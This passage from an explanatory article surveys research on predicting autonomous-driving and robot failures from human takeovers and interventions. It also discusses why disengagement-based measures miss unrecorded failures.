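To test the predictor, the group calculated how many failures would be avoided if a person drove whenever it gave a warning. They compared this with handing over at regular intervals for the same total time. The experiments in Catcher and Flappy Bird lacked such an equal-effort baseline. When a person drove a quarter of the time, the predictor improved the group's measure of safety over the baseline by 19 percent with the strictest threshold (5 degrees of steering or 2 km/h) and by 154 percent with the loosest (10 degrees or 5 km/h). The group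 suspects that the strict threshold picked up too much noise in how people drive.

On recordings of real drives, the predictor also beat a method that hands over control when the driving network is most uncertain. This supports the view that an agent's own uncertainty predicts its mistakes poorly. But no driver took over in response to a warning, so the figures don't account for late or clumsy handovers.

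The driving network failed especially often at intersections, partly because it had no information about the driver's route. The route is a missing feature because the view of an intersection is the same whether the driver is about to turn left or right, so more video of intersections would not help. A predictor can still learn that intersections are risky, much as a blind-spot model can learn that large white vehicles are. The mismatch labels at intersections are also noisy because both turns may be safe.

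Takeovers in a self-driving test car provide more direct labels. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used three months of test drives by BMW research cars. It counted a failure each time the automated system handed control back to the driver, which is called a disengagement. Its classifier predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80 percent accuracy.

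Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), extended this to six months of driving around Munich and 2,549 disengagements. He used the ten seconds of data before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second stretches of normal driving. Accuracy averaged 78.8 percent with data on the car's motion, 79.6 percent with its planned paths, 85.1 percent with camera images and 89.1 percent with all three. Seven seconds ahead, the combined version predicted over 86 percent of disengagements and gave false alarms in just under 15 percent of normal stretches.

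Those figures look less impressive at realistic disengagement rates. Half of the test cases ended in a disengagement, far more than on a real drive. Suppose one ten-second stretch in a thousand led to a disengagement, or about one every three hours. If the system made one prediction per stretch with the same error rates, it would raise a false alarm about every 67 seconds, and only one alarm in 175 would be right, so a driver would soon stop paying attention to them.

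It is also unclear how many of these failures were blind spots. A disengagement can come from the safety driver or from the car's own safety system, which reacts to problems such as low confidence in a detected object. In the second case, the system has already detected a sign of trouble. Kuhn points out that manual disengagements matter more, because the car would otherwise have kept driving, but his accuracy figures combine both kinds.

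The version of the classifier that used only the car's motion apparently learned to treat low speed as a warning sign. On average, the test cars began braking about six seconds before a disengagement and slowed noticeably in the last three. This version missed 20 percent of disengagements, and in those the car was going more than 50 percent faster than in the ones it caught. A car that mistakes an ambulance for an ordinary white vehicle has no reason to slow down, so a predictor that relies on slowing would be least useful there. Camera images help because they show the scene as well as the car's reaction to it.

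Another way around this is to compare the car with a second machine. Kuhn describes work by Fridman and colleagues, who trained their own steering network and used its disagreements with Tesla's Autopilot to predict disengagements five seconds ahead with 90 percent accuracy. Mismatched actions can apparently predict human takeovers even when both actions come from machines. But if both systems lacked the same feature, their actions would not differ near an ambulance.

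All of these predictors depend on having seen similar failures before. *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, a news item from Kuhn's university, TUM, makes this point and adds that each critical situation on a test drive becomes a new training example. The first car in a fleet to meet a new kind of danger gets no warning, though the resulting example may help the rest of the fleet.

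### Modeling why people step in

A model trained on takeovers learns about the operator as well as the machine. If operators come to trust a robot and step in less, a model trained on their behavior will rate the same actions as safer. Recent work tries to separate the operator's influence from the machine's.

Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula assigns a higher probability to an intervention when the person expects the robot to do badly. They use it to train two neural networks, one representing what the person would do and the other what the person expects the robot to do. The formula combines them to give the probability of an intervention at each step, and training adjusts both networks until the predictions fit the record of when people did and didn't step in. The first network then becomes the robot's new policy.

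The formula needs the values of actions, which the robot doesn't know. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions exponentially more often. Under this assumption, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the person would choose them:

> *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′) = ln π*ₕ*(*a* | *s*) − ln π*ₕ*(*a*′ | *s*).

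Here *Q* is the value of an action in situation *s*, and π*ₕ* is the person's policy. The method can therefore work without a reward function.

The method matched or beat competing methods on four simulated tasks, but the simulated overseers intervened according to the same formula that the method assumes. A test on a real robot arm was more convincing. The arm had to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole, and it succeeded in 80 percent of attempts after four rounds of training, each with three supervised runs. Its initial policy came from 120 human demonstrations rather than a simulator, so the experiment did not test transfer from simulation.

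Ten people then supervised the same arm, and the researchers checked how well the model predicted their interventions. The model did better than both an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds and a baseline that always predicted the person would not step in. That baseline was already right 60 to 70 percent of the time, because people intervened in about 30 to 40 percent of cases.

Two of the model's limitations matter for blind spots. It is based only on the current moment, although people often wait to see whether a robot recovers. It also assumes that people can accurately predict what the robot will do. Participants watched the robot make three attempts before they began, which may be enough to predict its behavior with one block and one hole, but an overseer's prediction is likely to be wrong at a blind spot.

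Showing the overseer what the agent is about to do avoids some of this guesswork. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a row of dots on the screen shows where a simulated car would go if it repeated its current action for one second. The person takes over if the dots lead to a crash. The system predicts the car's path but doesn't try to predict when the person will take over.

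To get more training data from each intervention, the method then applies the correction to the next few forecast positions as well, on the assumption that the person would still prefer it to the agent's action there. It trains the policy on all of these preferences. Ramakrishnan and colleagues carried corrections forward in a similar way in Catcher, but they used the labels to train a predictor rather than to change the policy.

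The number of forecast steps, *L*, involves a trade-off. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected reward of the learned policy falls short of the person's by at most an amount on the order of

> √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

The term δ_dist measures how much the situations in the training data differ from those the agent gets into. It shrinks as *L* grows, because the data then cover more of the situations the person kept the agent out of. The term δ_pref measures how often the copied correction is no longer what the person would do, and it grows with *L*. The remaining term, ε, is the error left over from training. In the driving tests, the best value of *L* was four steps, or 0.4 seconds. This is much shorter than the delays of several seconds measured in people who watch robots, so a late correction could easily put all its copied labels in the wrong place.

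All the results come from simulation, although real people supervised some of the driving. After 10,000 training steps, which took 12 minutes, the learned policy completed 76 percent of its test drives. A person had controlled the car for 29 percent of those training steps. The next-best method completed 46 percent of its test drives and needed a person for 49 percent of steps. Expert Intervention Learning, which treats a lack of intervention as approval, completed 1 percent.

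The forecast would help the driving agent's overseer, who would see dots running past the ambulance before the car reached it. On ice, it would mislead the overseer for the same reason that corrections carried forward would go wrong. Cai and colleagues found that the method still outperformed competing methods in driving when they added random errors of up to 25 percent to the forecasts, but the errors caused by ice would all be in the same direction.

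### Failures that nobody records

The researchers had a list of the true blind spots for Catcher, but no such list exists for a robot arm or a car, so trials on real machines have to measure something else.

TRANSIC measures whether the robot finished its task, which reveals little about rare failures. The arm stabilized the tabletop in all 20 attempts, but a robot that fails 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time. A fault that appears once in a thousand attempts would have only a 2 percent chance of appearing in 20, so the robot could have many such faults and still get a perfect score.

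The driving predictors have a different problem, because the same people supply the training labels and the test answers. Suppose 300 dangerous situations occur during test drives, and the safety driver or the car reacts to 255 of them. A model that predicts 204 of those 255 has a measured recall of 80 percent. If it also misses the other 45, its true recall is 68 percent, but nobody can calculate that figure without a record of the 45. If it flags one of the 45, the test counts a false alarm even though the danger was real.

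Drivers may also take over when the car would not have failed. Nobody finds out what the car would have done without the takeover, and Kuhn notes that not every disengagement prevented a crash. Some of the failures his model learned to predict may only reflect a cautious driver's habits.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the rate of disengagements, in which control passes from the car to the driver, is not a safety indicator, even though many individual disengagements are near misses worth studying. When the car detects no problem, safety depends on the driver reacting quickly and correctly. A falling rate may mean that the car has improved, that it drove on easier roads, or that its drivers have come to trust it.

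Researchers can recover part of the missing information by planting failures, as the TRANSIC group did with tape and short grippers. They can then count how many of the planted failures a method finds and how many it misses, on a real machine and with real people. But this only measures how well the method finds the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.
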